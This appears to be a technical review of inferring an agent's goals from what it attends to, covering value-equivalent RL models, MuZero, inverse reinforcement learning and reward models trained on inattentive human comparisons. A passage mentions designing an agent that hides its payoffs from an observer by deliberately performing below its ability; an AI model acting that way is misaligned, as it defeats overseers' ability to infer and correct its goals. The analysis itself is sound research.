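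They tested this in two experiments with 377 and 294 adults. In Mark Ho's account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people found their way through mazes of blocks with notches in them. At first the notches were useless, and people learned to treat each block as solid. In later mazes the notches provided shortcuts, but people often kept ignoring them. A model with both costs explained people's good and bad choices and how long they took.

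Suppose a shortcut saves two steps in each maze, and starting to think about notches takes as much effort as three steps. Switching to the new representation isn't worthwhile for a single maze, but it would be much better over ten. A person who keeps the old representation is using one that reflects the problems they used to face, so an observer who used it to infer their current goal would be misled.

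People can also choose how finely to represent something. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) asked 70 people to work out how flasks in an alchemy game affected one another, then use what they had learned to produce particular results. At each step, people chose coarse, medium or fine observations. Fine observations distinguished more values but were noisier, and medium ones were precise enough for the goals. People chose medium 43 per cent of the time, fine 38 per cent and coarse 19 per cent.

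Dai and colleagues conclude that people gradually compress what they observe towards the level their goals require. Over the four tasks, the share of medium choices rose from 35 to 46 per cent. But most of that rise came from people giving up coarse observations, whose share fell from 25 to 17 per cent, so the share of fine observations must have fallen by only about 3 points. People who chose medium more often tended to achieve more goals, although the correlation was just 0.24. Because every group of flasks came with similar goals, the experiment can't show whether people with more demanding goals would have chosen the fine observations.

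### Models that agree about value

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. A "model" in this field consists of the transition probabilities and a reward function (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). Designers have usually trained the model to predict next states as well as possible and left its use to a separate planning method. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020, *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*) argue against this old division between estimation and control. They say an agent whose model has limited capacity should use that capacity for the predictions its planning needs.

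A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, and a *value function* *v* gives the total future reward an agent expects from each state. Many planning methods start with a rough value function and improve it with repeated updates of the form

(*T*_π *v*)(*s*) = E[*r*(*s*,*a*) + γ *v*(*s*′)].

The policy supplies the action *a*, and the model supplies the reward *r* and the next state *s*′. The number γ is below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. Grimm and colleagues call two models *value equivalent* for chosen sets of policies and value functions if the models give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same updates from either model.

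For example, suppose the keeper of a pool can open a sluice or wait. Opening it leaves the water too low with probability 0.1, at the right level with probability 0.6 and flooding with probability 0.3. The keeper knows the immediate rewards and needs to model only the probabilities. If the only value function is 1 for the right level and 0 otherwise, the update for opening the sluice depends only on the 0.6. A model that gives flooding a probability of 0 and low water a probability of 0.4 is therefore value equivalent to the true one.

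The model starts with four free numbers, two for each action. We now add a value function for a rice farmer, who wants a flood. It is 1 for a flood and 0 otherwise, so the model must also get the 0.3 probability of a flood right. This fixes the 0.1 as well, because the probabilities add up to 1. The model's probabilities for waiting can still be anything, unless the set of policies includes one that waits.

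| Policies | Value functions | Free numbers left |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Right level | 3 |
| Open | Right level, flood | 2 |
| Open, wait | Right level | 2 |
| Open, wait | Right level, flood | 0 |

Only the true probabilities remain in the last row. Grimm and colleagues prove the general result that adding policies or value functions never enlarges the class of equivalent models, and that once the sets of policies and functions are rich enough, only the true model is left. The effect of adding a function depends on how different it is from the others. A third function worth 1 at the right level and 2 in a flood would add nothing, because it is a combination of the first two. Differences between goals also mattered in the frog-like simulations.

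### When the model is too small

An unlimited model could learn the true probabilities, which work for any policy and any value function. The choice of training goal matters more when the model can't represent them. Suppose that in the keeper's model, the probability of a flood is always one third that of the right level, when it should be half. Even with plenty of data from opening the sluice, the best model with this constraint depends on what it will be used for.

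| Model | Too low | Right | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Best for predicting outcomes | 0.10 | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| Best for valuing the right level | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Best for valuing a flood | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The second row uses *maximum likelihood*, the usual method, which chooses the model that makes the observed outcomes most probable. It estimates the chance of the right level as 0.675, although a model of the same size could have given the exact chance. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model in this way.

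The keeper and the rice farmer see the same data but come to different beliefs about how often the pool floods, which is an inference effect by the earlier definition. The farmer wants a flood but underestimates its chance, so this isn't wishful thinking. The errors come from fitting a small model to the number that matters most. An observer who knew the true probabilities and the model's limits could use these errors to tell the keeper from the farmer.

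Grimm and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on small tasks, including catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They limited the models' capacity and then planned with them. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than maximum-likelihood models, especially when capacity was most limited. The later paper *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the advantage as being able to ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

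A model may be able to disregard something without having to discard it. If the keeper's model has spare capacity, training it only on the right level doesn't push its estimate of the chance of a flood toward or away from the true value. The final estimate depends on the starting point and the method of training. An observer could learn the keeper's goal only by comparing several such models and seeing which predictions were always accurate.

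### MuZero

MuZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without being given a model of their rules. It turns its observations into an internal state. For any action, its model then calculates the next internal state, and from each internal state it predicts the reward, the value and the policy that its search would recommend. Training corrects these three predictions. MuZero never has to predict what the board or screen will look like, so training does not directly encourage its model to keep details such as a decorative border on the screen or the colour of the sky.

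Grimm and colleagues suggest that MuZero and several earlier programs learn models that are roughly value equivalent to the real game. They think MuZero may have done best because it trains its model on many sequences of actions and many functions. They call this a conjecture and acknowledge that it leaves out important details of each program.

MuZero's training covers many policies, but not equally. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tests how well the model predicts the value of policies other than the current one. It takes models and policies from different stages of MuZero's training and uses each model to evaluate each policy. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. It was also more accurate for sequences of actions that the current policy was likely to choose.

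This limits what MuZero can gain from planning. To find a much better policy, a planner has to evaluate it accurately enough to show that it is better, but the model is least reliable for unfamiliar behaviour. MuZero's search mainly considers actions that its policy already makes likely, which keeps the search where the model works well but makes it less likely to discover new behaviour.

The finding also changes what someone could infer from the model. If two copies of MuZero were both trained to win at chess, but one came to favour early attacks and the other patient defence, their models would probably be accurate about different positions. Those differences would show how each copy plays, even though both have the same goal. The theorem on general agents doesn't apply here because MuZero's range of goals is too narrow.

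### Models that reconstruct what they see

The Dreamer family of agents also learns a model and plans with it, by practising on sequences that the model generates. In most versions, the model is trained to reconstruct the agent's observations from its internal state as well as to predict the reward. The internal state must therefore hold enough information to redraw the screen, whether or not the agent needs all of it.

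Suppose an agent has to catch a small ball while an unrelated film plays behind it. The image is 64 by 64 pixels, and the ball covers 16 of them, or 0.4 per cent. A model trained only to minimise the average error per pixel would reduce that error far more by reproducing the film accurately than by reproducing the ball. If it had little capacity, it might keep the film and lose the ball. A model trained to predict reward and value would keep the ball and lose the film. A Dreamer agent trains for both, so the outcome depends on how heavily its designers weight each part.

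Reconstruction has advantages, however. If the designers later reward the agent for something in the film, a reconstructing model may already contain what it needs, while MuZero's may not. The networks with frozen encoders had the same problem on a small scale. A reconstructing model also learns from every picture, which helps when rewards are rare, because a model trained only on reward and value then has little to learn from until the agent first succeeds.

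So MuZero's model should carry a stronger trace of its goal than a Dreamer model trained with the same reward. A model trained to reconstruct images mostly reflects that objective instead, which is the same for all agents trained on the same images.

Designers have not settled on one approach. Rawat's survey still devotes a section to what a model's training target should be, and presents TD-MPC2 as the method on which the different approaches converge. TD-MPC2 trains its model to predict reward and value, as MuZero does, and also the model's own next internal state, without reconstructing observations.

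### Prediction first, goals later

A large language model learns to predict text before anyone trains it to follow instructions or solve problems. This first stage is called *pretraining*, and its loss is a goal in the sense used so far. Badger's comparison of encoders trained to predict text with encoders trained to reproduce it suggests that a model's internal states already reflect this goal before later training gives it another.

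That earlier goal is unusually broad. A detail in a text is worth keeping if some likely continuation depends on it, and a model that has to continue stories, proofs and recipes meets many kinds of continuation. In terms of value equivalence, pretraining resembles planning with a very large set of value functions, so few parts of the model can be wrong without consequence. This is only an analogy, because predicting a text about a pool differs from predicting the pool itself, and writers leave out a great deal.

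Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which people, another model or an automatic check scores the model's answers. Training starts from the pretrained weights, and many methods penalize answers that the pretrained model would have been unlikely to give. This penalty is a little like the switching cost in the mazes with notches, because it makes the model more likely to keep answering as it did before when new answers would score only slightly higher. But it applies to the model's answers and not to its internal states, which could change a lot while the answers stayed much the same.

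If pretraining has kept the information that the new reward depends on, the model can earn the reward by using that information differently, without changing those internal states. This was largely true of the models that Fedzechkina and colleagues questioned about pictures. If the reward depends on a distinction that is only weakly represented after pretraining, the earlier stages have to change to represent it more clearly.

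Keeping information doesn't normally lower the model's reward or raise its penalty, so a later goal should mainly sharpen distinctions and remove few. A model with little spare capacity could be an exception, since it might have to give up some distinctions to make room for others.

To test how a new goal changes a model's internal states, researchers could train two copies of the same pretrained model on the same prompts with different rewards, then give both the same text to read. This would be better than comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning, because further training of any kind changes a model's internal states. Any consistent difference between the two copies would have come from the rewards, but some of it might reflect the rewards only indirectly. Each copy learns from the answers it writes during training, so the copies could differ because they had trained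 on different answers, just as two copies of MuZero with different styles of play could differ because they had trained on different games.

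## Inferring a goal from what an agent attends to

Researchers who train two copies of a model on different rewards know the rewards. More often, an observer has a single agent and wants to infer its goal from what the agent knows and does. Under rational inattention, this is difficult because an agent's attention depends on both its payoffs and the cost of information, and the observer may know neither. Economists began with an easier case, in which they set the payoffs and had to infer only the cost.

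### Inferring the cost from known payoffs

Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, show how closely choices can bound the cost of information. The students who judged whether there were 49 or 51 red balls were right, on average, 67 per cent of the time for a prize of 5 points and 75 per cent for a prize of 95. If we treat the average student as one person, looking as carefully at the lower prize as at the higher one would have won them another 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 points on average. They didn't, so the extra care must have cost them at least 0.4 points' worth of effort. At the higher prize, the extra care won them 0.08 × 95 = 7.6 points on average, so it can't have cost more than that.

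Observing the student at intermediate prizes narrows this range. For a prize of 40 points, the student was right 71 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, going from 67 to 71 per cent cost between 0.2 and 1.6 points, and going from 71 to 75 per cent cost between 1.6 and 3.8, so the total is between 1.8 and 5.4. If the agent has only a finite number of ways to pay attention, observing enough well-chosen decisions can make such ranges as narrow as the observer likes.

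Choices cannot refute three assumptions about the cost of attention, even if the assumptions are false: inattention costs nothing, more information never costs less, and mixing two ways of looking costs no more than the average of their costs. Caplin and Dean prove that if any cost function explains a set of choices, so does one that satisfies all three.

### When the observer knows neither

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the general name for inferring payoffs from behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) covers the case in which both the payoffs and the information cost are unknown. One of its motivating examples is an enemy radar that adapts its sensing to its mission. An observer wants to infer that mission from the radar's responses.

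The observer, whom Krishnamurthy calls the analyst, watches an agent in at least two environments. The agent has the same prior and information cost in each, but different payoffs. The analyst knows the true state *x* and sees the action *a*, but never sees the signal the agent acted on. After enough observations, the analyst knows how often the agent takes each action in each state of environment *m*. Bayes's rule then gives *p*ₘ(*x*|*a*), the probability of each state when the agent has chosen *a*.

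The unknowns are the payoff *r*ₘ(*x*,*a*) of every action in every state, and a number *z*ₘ for the cost of the information that the agent gathered in each environment. Rational inattention can explain the choices if and only if some values of these unknowns satisfy two sets of inequalities, which restate Caplin and Dean's tests for improving switches and cycles. The first set applies within each environment. For every action *a* that the agent takes and every alternative *b*,

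Σₓ *p*ₘ(*x*|*a*) [*r*ₘ(*x*,*b*) − *r*ₘ(*x*,*a*)] ≤ 0,

so the agent could not have done better by always choosing *b* when it chose *a*. The second set compares every pair of environments *m* and *l*:

*R*ₘ(*m*) − *z*ₘ ≥ *R*ₘ(*l*) − *z*ₗ.

Here *R*ₘ(*l*) is the most the agent could expect to earn from the payoffs in *m* by using the information it gathered in *l*.

These inequalities rarely have a single solution. With two states, two actions and two environments, there are ten unknowns and only six inequalities. For example, suppose the agent has to name one of two equally likely states and wins a prize for being right. It is right 75 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in the other. If the prizes are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the comparison between environments becomes

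0.15 *r*₁ ≤ *z*₂ − *z*₁ ≤ 0.15 *r*₂.

Prizes of 10 and 20 satisfy this if the more careful look costs 2 more than the other. Prizes of 1 and 100 also satisfy it if the more careful look costs 5 more. The analyst can conclude only that the second prize is at least as large as the first.

Under a Shannon cost, the analyst could say that the second prize is exactly twice the first, because the odds of being right rose from 3:1 to 9:1. All the extra precision comes from the assumption about the cost, and that assumption fit the results with the red and blue balls poorly.

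Without further restrictions, even a constant payoff with free information passes, since an agent with no preference among outcomes might take any action. Krishnamurthy rules out this solution by requiring every inequality to hold with some margin. This doesn't determine which of the other solutions is true, since both pairs of prizes above would pass with a margin of 0.4. Some methods then choose the payoffs with the largest margin, which gives a single answer, but the agent's real payoffs may have a smaller margin.

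Caplin and Dean infer more from the agent's choices by assuming that the same prize is worth the same to the agent in every problem. They prove that this assumption can rule out every possible goal, using an argument that goes roughly as follows. Suppose a café puts tea in one of two covered cups and coffee in the other, and a customer may lift the lids before choosing. On days when there is also an open cup of tea, the customer looks under the lids and always takes the covered cup with tea. On other days, the customer always takes the left-hand cup without looking.

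The customer's choices on the first kind of day imply a preference for tea. Since the customer could have had tea without lifting any lids, lifting them must cost nothing. But then the customer should also lift them on the other days, to avoid getting coffee. No preference between the drinks can explain both habits, whatever the cost of looking and whichever cup the customer thought more likely to hold the tea. The contradiction would disappear if tea could be worth less on days without an open cup, as Krishnamurthy's version would allow.

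Krishnamurthy presents his theorem without numerical results and points to earlier applications. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (2019) uses this approach to estimate the payoffs and information costs of YouTube commenters. According to Krishnamurthy, the behaviour of groups of commenters was consistent with rational inattention, and the predictions were remarkably accurate. This supports the theory as a description of how people comment, but it is weaker evidence about what they want, because different payoffs that fit the data may predict the same comments.

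### Different goals with the same trace

Stronger assumptions about the cost make the set smaller, but some ambiguities remain even if the Shannon cost is exactly right. Someone who is right 75 per cent of the time in a choice between two equally likely states has odds of 3 to 1, so the prize divided by the price of a nat must be ln 3, or about 1.1. The prize could be $1.10 with a price of $1, or $110 with a price of $100. The observer can't tell whether the person has little at stake and finds the task easy, or has a lot at stake and finds it hard.

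The same problem arises with each of the two quantities the autopilot tracks. At a constant penalty per bit, the remaining variance is proportional to the penalty divided by the weight on errors. If the remaining variance is four times as large for sideways position as for altitude, errors in altitude may matter four times as much. Or the errors could matter equally, if a bit about sideways position carries four times the penalty of a bit about altitude, perhaps because the instrument is harder to read.

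If the observer does know these prices, they can infer Θ, the matrix of penalties on estimation errors, from the sensor. But different goals can produce the same Θ. In the earlier example of two drifts, the weights for sideways position were 1 on squared error and 2 on squared effort, which made Θ equal to 1. If the weight on effort rises to 6, Θ is still 1. The autopilot then corrects a third of each estimated deviation instead of half, so a mistaken estimate leads to a smaller wrong action, but later corrections are penalized more. In this system the two changes cancel exactly. Two autopilots that weight fuel differently would therefore choose the same sensor and have the same uncertainty.

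An agent's surroundings can also make it impossible to infer its goal from what it attends to. Under the power-law code for vision, for example, if all angles are equally common, an animal that seeks accuracy and one that seeks reward have the same precision at every angle.

A cautious agent can look like one with more capacity. Kasa (2003), in *Robustness and Information Processing*, studies an agent that tracks a single changing quantity with a Kalman filter. He compares limited capacity with a concern for *robustness*, which means the agent suspects its model is wrong and prepares for the most damaging errors the model might plausibly contain. The worst errors make its mistakes persist, so the agent protects itself by responding more strongly to new readings, which means using a higher filter gain. Giving a capacity-limited agent more capacity also raises its gain. Kasa concludes that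 a higher gain could mean either more concern for robustness or more capacity.

An observer who knows the dynamics can sometimes do better than this. Suppose the quantity returns to its average at a rate of 1 per second, and its signal-to-noise ratio is 8. Kasa's formulas then give the ordinary filter a gain of 2. A shortage of capacity alone can only lower that gain, and a concern for robustness alone can only raise it. If the agent has both, the ambiguity returns. When its gain rises from 2.2 to 2.4, it may have become more worried about its model, or it may have been very worried all along and gained capacity, from 1.1 to 1.2 nats per second, so that it can now respond more as it wanted to. Kasa's result covers only the estimation of a single quantity, so watching what the agent does with its estimates might separate the two explanations.

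### What narrows the answer

Actions do help an observer distinguish the two autopilots that have the same sensor. One corrects half of its estimated error and the other a third, so an observer who sees both the sensor and the controller can tell that the autopilots put different weights on effort.

An observer can separate how much an agent values accuracy from how much effort accuracy takes by changing the stakes by a known amount. Suppose the observer pays the agent extra for accuracy about altitude, adding 1 to the weight the agent already gives to squared errors. If the remaining variance falls by half, the original weight was 1. If it falls by only a fifth, the original weight was 4, because the payment raised the weight by a smaller proportion. The observer can then use the weight and the variance to calculate how much effort each bit of information takes. This calculation assumes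 that every bit takes the same effort, so an agent that finds each extra bit harder to get than the last would seem to care more about altitude than it does.

It also helps to know the cost of information, which is easiest when the observer can count the units it comes in. Krishnamurthy's example is a detector that takes one measurement at a time until the evidence is strong enough to decide between two states. Suppose an inspector in one factory misclassifies 10 per cent of parts after an average of 5 tests each. In another factory, where mistakes are more serious, the same inspector misclassifies 2 per cent after an average of 10.5 tests. The more careful method takes 5.5 more tests per part and avoids 0.08 mistakes. A mistake must therefore be at most as bad as about 69 extra tests (5.5/0.08) in the first factory, and at least that bad in the second.

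A third factory, where the inspector makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time after 7.5 tests, tightens these limits. A mistake is now worth at most 50 tests in the first factory, at least 100 in the second, and between 50 and 100 in the third. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) develops the method for problems of this kind and makes the general point that observing an agent in more environments leaves a smaller set of payoffs that fit its behaviour.

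Most demands on attention are harder to count than tests. Kasa's review of the psychology gives little reason to expect that a person's capacity measured in one task will carry over to another. Practice raises people's measured capacity. Two tasks also interfere with each other much less when people hear one and see the other than when both use the same sense. And people often make mistakes because a perfect performance isn't worth the effort, so an observer can't conclude from their mistakes that they have reached a limit.

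These methods also assume that the agent isn't trying to mislead the observer. Krishnamurthy discusses how to design a radar that hides its payoffs by deliberately acting less intelligently than it could. An honest agent can also fail the tests if the observer has seen too few of its choices to estimate the probabilities well.

### Missing information and spare information

An agent's ignorance can reveal more about its goal than its knowledge does. For example, a robot's job might be to pick up some of the four blocks from the section on the information bottleneck and leave the others. There are 16 possible jobs, from picking up nothing to picking up everything. If the robot's encoder keeps only colour, the robot can do just four of them perfectly (picking up nothing, the red blocks, the blue blocks or everything), which is evidence against the other 12. If the encoder keeps both colour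 and shape, the robot could do all 16, so an observer can't rule any out without knowing that keeping the extra information took resources.

Missing information is evidence against a goal only if an agent with that goal would have found it worth the effort to get. The robot might need to know a block's shape for its job, but shape might be too hard for it to detect, or it might work in a factory where nearly every block is a cube. Its designer might also have given it a sensor built for something else. So the observer still needs to know about the robot's surroundings and the options it had, but not its exact payoffs.

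It is also harder to show that an agent lacks information than to show that it has it. Caplin and Dean prove that an agent's real information must be at least as detailed as the information its choices reveal. Someone who wears the same coat in rain and snow may still know which it is. An optimal agent with a Shannon cost would not find out, but real agents, including the models that Fedzechkina and colleagues questioned about pictures, often know things they aren't using.

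Looking inside an agent avoids this problem but introduces another. An observer may fail to find information because their method is too weak, as Badger's decoders may have been. The inference is safest when the encoder is simple or noisy enough for the observer to calculate what it must have lost.

*Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (2021) applies the inverse method to neural networks trained to classify images. It finds that their decisions satisfy the two sets of inequalities by a large margin, which makes it less likely that the networks passed only because the test is lenient. It also reconstructs a set of payoffs and information costs that all explain the decisions equally well. But the method uses only the networks' decisions, so it can't rule out any of these payoffs by checking what information the networks' internal states omit.

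A good test of this inference would use the networks that Schaffner and colleagues trained on striped patches under two different reward schemes. An observer given only the encoders and the frequencies of the angles could guess which reward each network had learned from, then check the answer. Success would show that the method can choose between two known candidates, which is much easier than finding an unknown goal among all possible ones.

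### Learning from inattentive people

Developers of language models infer people's goals on a large scale from choices made with limited attention. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict the choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, asks what the reward model learns when the people comparing answers are inattentive.

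Reward models usually rely on the *Bradley–Terry* formula, in which each answer has a score and the log odds that people prefer one answer to another equal the difference between their scores. (Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are zero for an even split.) Xing replaces this with

log odds = η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the difference in reward that a person would see after thinking carefully about everything relevant. The multiplier β measures how much of that difference affects the person's choice, given their attention to this pair. The default η covers influences that don't depend on the difference, such as a habit of choosing the first answer or the longer one.

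If people split evenly between two answers, the answers may be about equally good (small Δ), or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice, such as avoiding a subtle error (small β). The Bradley–Terry formula gives a small difference in reward in both cases. This matters most for answers that look good but are misleading, because they take the most attention to judge.

Equal attention to every pair does no harm, since it multiplies all the scores by the same number. A consistent liking for a familiar format also fits the formula, but the reward model then learns it as part of what people want on reflection. When attention varies between pairs, the reward model can get the ranking wrong even if most people choose the better answer in every pair.

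Xing gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. B and C could be worked solutions with the same layout, so that the mistake in C stands out beside B, while A uses a different method that takes effort to compare with either. The percentages below are for one of the settings that Xing considers.

| Pair | True difference | People who prefer the better answer | Reward model's prediction |
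|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 88% | 75% |

The reward model ranks B above A, although 60 per cent of people prefer A to B. When each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their overall win rate. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, while B wins 64 per cent because it beats C so often. A language model trained on these scores would learn to write answers like B.

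More comparisons would not correct the ranking, because the percentages in the table are already exact. A more flexible model would not recover the true rewards either. Xing proves that if defaults can take any value, every possible set of rewards fits the data. Without defaults, the majorities in this example give the right order of rewards but not the sizes of the differences between them. Rewards of 100, 1 and 0 would fit as well as 2, 1 and 0, with less attention to the pairs that include A.

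Inattention also makes each comparison less informative. Suppose there are no defaults and people choose the better of two answers 52.5 per cent of the time. Xing's bound implies that identifying the better answer with at most a 5 per cent chance of error takes at least 325 comparisons. If people are half as attentive, the minimum rises to about 1,300.

These results are theorems about the formula with η and β, which Xing motivates with rational inattention but does not derive from it in general. The logit rule for a Shannon cost has the same form, with β equal to one divided by the price of information, but it gives the probability of a choice in a single state of the evidence. A set of comparisons averages over many states, and the average may not follow the formula. Xing also does not train a language model on such comparisons, so the results don't show how much inattention would change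 a model's behaviour.

Xing tested a prediction of the theory on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If one set of scores explains everyone's choices, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. In the example above they add up to 2. In the Chatbot Arena votes, patterns that no set of scores could produce made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where a single set of scores was correct. If a single set of scores were correct, the probability of a share at least as large as 4.2 per cent would be 0.008.

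The departure is real but small. It makes the formula lose only 0.0034 bits per vote, and part of that loss is sampling noise. It may have nothing to do with attention, because the votes came from many people with different requests, and pooling people who want different things can produce the same pattern. The evidence for the departure also weakened, to a probability of 0.06, when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

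Xing's other data come from an earlier experiment in which 25 people judged 31,854 times which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true differences, so Xing could measure β directly. β varied sixfold between people. Their choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), but their response times carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

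Xing suggests that developers record response times to help tell close pairs from pairs whose difference is hidden. We can't tell from the bars how well this would work, because a slow response to them usually meant a small difference. Someone comparing two long answers may also be slow because they are searching hard for a large but subtle difference, or quick because they have given up.
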